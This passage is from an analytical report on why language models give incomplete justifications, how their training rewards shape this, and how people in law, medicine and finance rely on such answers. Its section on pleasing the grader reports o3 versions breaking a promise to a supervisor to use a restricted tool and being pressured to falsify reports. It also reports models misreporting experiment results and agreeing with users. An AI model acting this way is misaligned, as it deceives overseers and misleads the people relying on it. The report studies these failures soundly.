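The strongest objection is that rewarding only the final answer can still encourage sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) studies a common training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and reach it 40% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.65. Sound attempts average 0.25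 above that and flawed ones 0.25 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model produced correct answers with correct reasoning more often after this training, with a smaller model judging the reasoning. *FAPO* reports that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning became less common as training went on but did not disappear.

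Their argument assumes that sound reasoning is right more often than flawed reasoning, which is reasonable for hard mathematics problems but may not hold for legal questions. Suppose 95% of the contracts in a training set follow the usual rule. A model that always assumes the usual rule will be right 95% of the time, while one that works through every reading but gets one case in ten wrong will be right only 90% of the time. Rewarding the final answer would therefore favour assuming the usual rule. This is an inference, but it would help explain why models in *Generative Gap Filling* did so much worse when a clause reversed the usual rule.

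Rewarding only the final answer can also preserve habits that make a justification hard to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent (a model that answers questions by looking things up) with rewards only for correct answers. The agent kept answering from memory, and its score levelled off below that of a smaller published system.

### Rewarding steps or a checklist

Developers can also reward the reasoning, either by scoring each written step or by using a rubric that lists what a good solution to the particular problem must do. Suppose the answer key for the reimbursement question lists $0, and a model gives that answer without mentioning that the approval requirement might cover only meals.

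| What the developer rewards | Likely reward for this answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Full | Ignores the reasoning |
| Each written step | High, because each step is defensible | Cannot score a step that the model never wrote |
| Points in a rubric | Reduced, if the rubric mentions the second reading | Someone must anticipate the omission |

Step rewards are better suited to catching false statements than omissions. They are also harder to collect than final-answer rewards and easier to exploit if badly specified, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the subject. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Correctness* that training directly on step scores is unstable. They instead used the scores to choose training examples, keeping right answers with well-supported steps and wrong answers with poorly supported ones. This improved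 both accuracy and reasoning.

Mang and colleagues trained a model with a separate rubric for each problem and compared it with one rewarded only for final answers. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. The model trained with rubrics produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other model. Unexplained jumps to the answer were 71% less common with rubrics.

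The contest has only 30 problems, and a client who asks once gets one attempt rather than 1,024. The drop in unexplained jumps is more relevant because it is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how a model justifies its answers. Rubrics may not work as well in law or medicine, where experts would have to agree on which alternatives an answer should mention.

### Learning to please the grader

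A model may also learn to produce what it predicts graders will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

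| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. The grader's influence also grew during training on harmless choices of coding style, while the relative influence of users and developers changed little.

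These results come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They did not measure whether the model's justifications were complete. If a reward-seeking model expects graders to like confident, well-organised answers, it may well provide them even when another interpretation deserves discussion. But it might also provide complete answers if it expected graders to check for completeness.

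Training can also make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't please the grader. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany rewarded behaviour. A confident tone could spread this way if confident answers happened to be right more often.

### Scoring that punishes "I don't know"

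Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a 40% chance of being right therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess might be right, so developers who choose the highest-scoring model will tend to choose one that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine used this kind of scoring, and the other gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

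They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, but that does not match its formula). A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 40% sure has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points and should abstain. With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right has a positive expected score.

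The mathematics shows that an incentive exists, but not how much it has affected the models people use. To measure that, researchers would have to train similar models under different scoring rules. Models do not seem to weigh penalties this way when a prompt states them, since changing the penalty's size made little difference in Kim and Jung's tests. Penalties during training might have a stronger effect.

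A better scoring rule could reduce invented answers but not eliminate them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input.

The proposal also helps less when a text has more than one reading than when facts are missing. The best reply to the reimbursement question is that the Company owes $0 or $4,000, depending on what the approval requirement covers. This is more useful than "I don't know", but a benchmark with a single correct answer might give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* proposes rewards that give credit for a conditional answer, which is closer to what an adviser needs.

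### Matching causes to failures

Experiments provide much better support for some of these causes than for others:

| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Failures it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting one-sided professional text | Inferred | Leaving out another reading, or assuming that an unusual contract follows the usual rule |
| Training on human preferences | Shown by experiment, mostly in small models | Selective evidence, missing caveats and agreement with the user |
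| Rewarding only the final answer | Shown by experiment in mathematics, inferred in law, medicine and finance | Unstated assumptions and unexplained jumps to a right answer |
| Pleasing the grader | Shown by experiment in coding, but the link to incomplete reasons is inferred | Reasons that suit the grader more than the user |
| Scoring that punishes abstention | Incentive proved mathematically, effect on models inferred | Invented figures and premature closure |

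In *CausalT5k*, models often pointed out the flaw in a causal claim and then endorsed the claim anyway, which is difficult to explain with any of these causes. Rewarding correct final answers should discourage this, because the final answer was wrong. A reluctance to abstain does not explain it either, since the models had already found the reason to reject the claim. Preference training is the most plausible cause, because it can make a model more likely to agree with a claim in the prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after preference training.

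## How do the strongest models compare with professionals?

There is some evidence that professionals give incomplete reasons as often as models do, which would make this less of a problem in models. The two annotators who labelled contract statements disagreed on about a fifth of them, and physicians averaged 66% on medical questions that invite a habitual answer. Practising lawyers did much worse than models at inferring a hidden clause. Two studies from 2026 compared models and professionals directly on the same questions.

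### Answers that law professors preferred

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors from US law schools wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after a contracts class. The professors answered the questions themselves, then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written each one. Over 2,918 comparisons, the models won 75.33% of the time on average and performed about as well as the best professors, according to the abstract as quoted in Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins*.

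The professors could also flag an answer as pedagogically harmful, for example because it might mislead a student. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12% of their colleagues', according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. If flags were independent, a student who asked ten questions would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one flagged answer from a model, and about a 72% chance from a professor.

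Hiding the source was important because lawyers tend to mark down work they believe a model wrote. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students consistently rated documents as more correct when they were labelled as human-written. They also preferred longer documents to brief ones, and hiding the source does not correct for that preference. If the models in the contracts study wrote longer answers than the professors did, length may account for part of the models' lead.

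The low rate of flags is indirect evidence that serious omissions were uncommon, at least on these questions. Contracts professors are much better than most graders at noticing when an answer leaves out a reading that matters, and they would be likely to flag an answer that presented a disputed rule as settled. However, neither the preferences nor the flags directly measured whether an answer covered every important reading.

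A student's question is easier than a client's in one respect, because the student has usually identified the issue already. A student who asks "How do courts decide what a trailing phrase applies to?" is practically asking for both canons. The employee with ten unapproved trips would ask only whether the Company has to pay, and might not mention clause 5. The professors' questions did not test whether a model would request the rest of the contract.

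### Physicians and emergency cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, with hundreds of physicians across six experiments. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For three stages of each patient's visit, o1 and two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) listed the possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists and almost never said they could tell which came from a model. The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

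| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admitted to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Premature closure should do the most damage at that stage, so the result is good evidence that o1 was no more prone to it than these two doctors, given the same notes. By the time patients were admitted, o1 led the first physician by only 62 cases to 60.

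The comparison is limited because it included only two physicians, and the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to a press release that said the model had beaten doctors at "emergency room decisions". The task was to give a second opinion from the notes, after hospital staff had already chosen what to ask the patient and which tests to run. Models handled these choices badly when Braitsch and colleagues made them request each fact.

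The results also seem to conflict with the high failure rates that Rao and colleagues reported for differential diagnoses, mostly because the two studies scored answers differently. Rao and colleagues used all-or-nothing scoring, while Brodeur and colleagues passed any list that contained the right diagnosis or something very close. In their study, o1-preview included the exact diagnosis in 78% of 143 difficult published cases and ranked it first in 52%. Many of those lists would probably have failed the stricter test.

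Unlike the law study, this one tried to measure how complete the reasoning was, in two ways. Physicians graded written reasoning on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale that gives credit for explaining the leading diagnosis and the alternatives to it. o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents, who are still in training. The researchers also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out, appeared on the first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than the physicians' result, and in a quarter of cases the model listed 62% or fewer.

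o1-preview was far ahead at writing up its reasoning but had no clear lead at including the possibilities that matter most. The second comparison had only 18 cases, so it could easily have missed a real lead. The doctors may also have scored lower on the first measure simply because doctors tend to write terse notes. Still, anyone who judged by the write-ups alone would have overestimated the model's advantage.

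The other experiments also favoured the model, though some were very small. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, while physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases kept unpublished so that models could not memorise them, it scored 97% against 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. An early version of the paper was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but the published title drops the word "superhuman". The early version reported no improvement over earlier results in estimating probabilities or in the triage lists.

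Because o1 dates from 2024, these results probably understate what current models can do with the same notes.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Evidence from mathematics rules out the most extreme version of the surface-cue explanation, that models cannot do structural reasoning at all. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If a proof covers only one of two possible cases, the checker rejects it, however well it reads.

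Models now write long proofs that pass automated checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, Anthropic's new model took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of the counterexample also passed the checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

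The Fermat proof is the least original of the three, since mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but it may be the most relevant to incomplete justifications. In published proofs, mathematicians leave out many steps that experts take for granted, much as lawyers leave out background norms, but a formal proof has to include every step. A model that can formalize one of the longest arguments in mathematics can supply unstated premises and work through every case.

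The failures in law, medicine and finance therefore probably occur because models do not always use their ability to reason structurally. A general lack of that ability is not a plausible explanation. The models that left out a reading of a contract were mostly weaker than the ones that wrote these proofs, but their task was also far easier.

Models get feedback in mathematics that they don't get when giving contract advice. When a checker rejects a step, the model can locate the gap and try again. The public also sees mainly the successes. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Retraction Watch reports that the company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. This is remarkable for research mathematics. But nobody filters the answer an employee gets about a travel claim, and no program rejects it for covering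 only one reading.

### Work that no program can mark

Professional work usually has no automatic checker, so researchers have people compare a model's output with what they would expect from an employee. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did this with its own work. Its first round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a member of staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

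One of the mistakes closely resembles the gaps in professional justifications. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A missing answer could mean that the model was unable to do the task or that the limit had cut it off, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who did not know about the limit would have found that conclusion reasonable.

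*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in the second round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly equal scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own justification may not reveal what it left out.

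Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation that studies AI, and a law firm would set different ones. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* is closer to legal practice. It gives models files and software and scores their work against rubrics. Experts from law firms including Latham & Watkins and Cravath contributed to the legal part, which covers drafting and reviewing contracts, legal research and advising clients. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% on the legal part, Claude Fable 5 67.4% and Claude Opus 5 66.5%. These scores measure a model against a list of requirements, which a lawyer might not fully meet either. They are not comparable with the 75% in the professors' study, which measures a model against another person's attempt.

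Law and finance are also among the 11 fields in GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in late November, days after Epoch had placed it well behind Fable 5.2. Both rankings may be right for the tasks they used. GDPx averages about 19 tasks per field, too few to draw strong conclusions about law or finance separately.

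The Remote Labor Index applies the strictest standard, because a project counts only if human evaluators judge the model's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the projects as real freelance jobs in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index launched, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of its 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% eight months later, more than six times the original rate.

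It helps that people judged the work in both Epoch's test and the freelance one, because a model grading open-ended work could easily miss the same omission as the model that produced it. When a model gave the failed Polish legal judgments high marks, its feedback dealt more with surface features than with substance, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*.

### Does checkability explain the pattern?

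Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own experiment, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. This gap may explain why models can settle a famous conjecture but misreport a pilot experiment. It is also consistent with the use of automatic rewards in training, which suit proofs and programs better than legal advice.

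If checkability were the whole explanation, models would do well on the first three tasks in this table and badly on the last two.

| Task | Can a program check the result? | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, at every step | Settled famous open problems |
| Inventing a way to train AI | Yes, by running experiments | Achieved at most 15% of the human-made gain |
| Financial tables with no formula given | Yes, against an answer key | Completed 39% correctly at best |
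| Short questions on contract law | No | Beat professors in 75% of comparisons |
| Epoch's own work | No | Never met the employee standard |

The second row comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one in a research paper they had never seen. Each agent could measure its progress and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but even the best fell far short. Performance also differs between checkable fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra trailed by only three points, so the research test is the better counterexample.

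Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably reply that a student's question about contract law isn't open-ended in their sense. They describe the work they want to test as long and messy, and a short answer to a clear question is neither. If so, length and messiness explain at least part of the pattern, so how easily the work can be checked can't explain all of it.

Part of the difference may come from when the model's work is checked. A proof checker identifies errors while the model is working. A financial table may have an answer key, but the model has no access to it, so the task is much like giving advice without feedback during the work. An experiment on a new training method provides feedback along the way, but each result costs money and does not show what to try next.

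Whether the model has to notice what is missing probably matters even more. Models compared well with professionals on the contracts questions, which named the issue, and on the emergency records, which contained the facts that staff had thought worth collecting. In the financial tables, the model had to supply the definition, and in Epoch's pilot experiment, it had to ask why the answers were missing. The models in *KWBench* showed a similar gap between explaining a concept and applying it unprompted.

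This explanation is an inference from tests that differ in many other ways. A direct test would present each of the professors' 40 questions in two forms, one that names the legal issue and one that only describes what happened, as a client would. If the models' lead over the professors shrank in the second form, that would strongly support the explanation. The professors might also do worse, since they too would have to find the issue.

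### Which failures have newer models repeated?

Some of the best-known failures come from models that nobody would now choose for advice, so they are not fair evidence against current models. Other failures have recurred in models released in 2026.

| Failure | Newest models with results | Seen in 2026 models? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging entailment by shared words | GPT-4o | Unknown, but GPT-4o had already improved greatly on BERT |
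| Subtracting the small kiwis | o1-preview | Unknown |
| Noticing a flaw in a causal claim, then endorsing the claim | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only in similar single cases, such as the child with appendicitis |
| Writing legal judgments that only look sound | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Unknown |
| Misleading people more after preference training | Small models from 2024 and 2025 | Unknown |
| Choosing a wrong option when no option is right | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Yes |
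| Treating an assumption as part of the contract | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Expecting an unusual clause to follow the usual rule | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Getting financial tables wrong without the formula | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| Not mentioning a hint that changed the answer | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | Yes |

It is unclear whether the failures in the top half of the table persist. On medical questions that invite a habitual answer, the best models went from below the physicians' average to above it within about a year, which is a good reason not to assume that the failures persist.

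Most of the repeated failures involve something missing from the text, such as a right option, a definition or a warning that a clause is unusual. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) provides another example. It tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Indian judges used to have broad discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract instead of paying compensation, but an amendment made such orders the rule, subject to exceptions. The systems often applied the old rule, sometimes with high confidence. That rule presumably appears far more often than the new one in their training text. GPT-5.2 made high-confidence errors in 4 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. Meta AI rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. These differences show that a user's risk depends greatly on the product, even among systems tested at the same time.

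Very little of this evidence covers the newest models. The hint tests included Claude Fable 5, and one of the tests with missing options used a GPT-6 model, but the contract, diagnosis and accounting tests all used models at least one generation behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests therefore probably overstate the error rates of the best models on sale in December 2026. It is hard to guess by how much, because two models with nearly equal benchmark scores were 17 points apart on real work in Epoch's test.

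The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and had early access to Fable 5.2, judges it close to most human experts on most intellectual work at a computer, but well behind in some areas (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He adds that these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers accurately but misinterpreted them.

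## What happens when people rely on these answers?

An incomplete justification does little harm if the reader notices the gap and asks about it. Researchers have mostly tested whether people accept wrong answers, which is a slightly different question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented model called Theta that was right half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

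| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask more when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People agreed with Theta more often when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over replies with and without links. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 for replies without links).

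The last column may matter most for incomplete justifications, because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a reader could learn of a second interpretation. Some participants said that one-sentence answers felt incomplete, so people do notice when an answer gives no reasons, but it is probably much harder to notice when one of several reasons is missing.

People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time even when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can find a contradiction like this by rereading the text, but can't find an omission that way.

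These figures overstate how much Theta misled people. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer anyway.

There is also a good argument for explanations. Explanations without links raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so they would help overall if a model were right more than about 30% of the time. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score 72% with explanations and 63% without. Someone who always agreed with the model would score 90%. Deferring to a good model is therefore often sensible, but it does harm in the unusual cases where the model is weak.

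Links were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

There is less evidence on the effect of tone. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some ways of expressing uncertainty led people to rely on models more appropriately and others did not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. The Polish examiners' admission that polished writing had impressed them at first suggests that tone may matter, but it did not come from a controlled comparison.

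### Doctors who received wrong advice

A doctor may already know of the diagnosis a model leaves out. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

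The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points.

Some of that difference arises because the comparison group saw error-free recommendations, so even a physician who ignored every planted error would have had less help. A third group with no model would have separated this effect from the harm done by the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which the accuracy of 223 health professionals fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendations were wrong, so bad advice can be worse than none. The same review reports that people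 defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, which is worrying because omissions are hard to check.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were only ratings, so people can defer even without a persuasive justification.

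Less experienced people also have the most to gain. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it. The people who most need a model's help therefore also seem to have the most trouble recognizing its errors.

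### The public and medical chatbots

Patients have less knowledge to check an answer against, and they have to decide what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios to treat as their own symptoms. Participants chose the kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used its usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

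When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using the models.

Reading the conversations allowed Bean and colleagues to see where the information disappeared:

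| Stage | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points, occurred between the scenario and the model's replies. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited a narrow answer.

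The models contributed to this loss too. Two replies expanded on a single term in the participant's message that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were following surface cues. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

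The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random picks from the model's suggestions.

Mentioning the alternatives may not be enough. The participants often had several possibilities, including a right one, but could not tell which fitted. An employee who is told that the Company owes "$0 or $4,000" also needs to know what would decide between the two, such as how clause 5 would work under each reading.

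The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, which favours long lists, and the models working alone may have named more conditions than the participants did. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because everyone gave a single answer. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. This gap is much smaller, and the models' own score was unimpressive.

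The participants were also healthy people working from a script. Real patients know more about their symptoms and have more reason to persist, though they may be frightened or in pain.

The study's models date from 2024. *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by one of the study's co-authors, argues that research on newer models used for triage suggests the same problems remain. Better models could reduce the first loss by asking more questions, but the newer ones that Handler and colleagues tested seldom did so when a low-risk question was vague. Their effect on the second loss is harder to predict without testing them on people. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people had.

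### What investors believe, and what they do

People who use AI for financial advice don't always seem to act on what they know about its limits. In July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Most knew that AI can be inaccurate (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%). Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tool told them.

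Many also expected protection that does not exist. About 44% believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice.

A larger survey, the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, covered 5,026 adults of all ages in April 2026 and found more caution. Only 26% considered AI tools a reliable source of financial information or advice. Among people who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it did not know something. That distinction matches what the tests of abstention found.

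Most of the people who had used AI to choose a financial product said they had checked its advice. Depending on the product, 62–80% said they compared it with other information, 13–21% spoke to someone at a financial firm, and 14–25% followed the suggestion. These self-reports may overstate how much people check, since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source. Checking also works better for some errors than for others. People can confirm an interest rate on a bank's website, but they are unlikely to learn there that paying off a debt would be better than opening a savings account.

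It is less clear how often the advice is wrong. According to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), Saturn put 121 financial questions to 18 popular models, asked each question five times, and judged 57% of the answers wrong. On "harder" questions, the figure was 88%. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advisers, so it gains if the public distrusts general chatbots. It says in *The State of AI in Advice* that it works with more than 650 advice firms.

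The overall figure depends heavily on how many hard questions Saturn included. If half of them were hard, the error rate on the rest would be 26%. The figure also depends on what counts as wrong, and an outdated tax allowance can have very different consequences from a missing caveat. The result justifies caution about specific questions, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user gets bad advice.

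Which?, a consumer organisation that doesn't sell advice software, found similar faults on a smaller scale when it put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025. Its write-up, *Can you trust AI?*, lists incomplete advice as a recurring problem, especially on legal questions, where the tools often overlooked that rules can differ between parts of the UK. The tools also rarely suggested consulting a professional about legal and financial matters.

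Research at MIT's business school was more favourable. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that models encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged, though the advice often failed to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment. The favourable findings need not conflict with Saturn's result, because a model can recommend a sound savings plan and still get a tax rule wrong.

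As in the medical study, people who knew less also benefited less from the same models. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that questions written by more financially literate people produced advice that led to higher simulated wealth.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion containing AI errors, including invented case citations. Lawyers from an opposing firm had found the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

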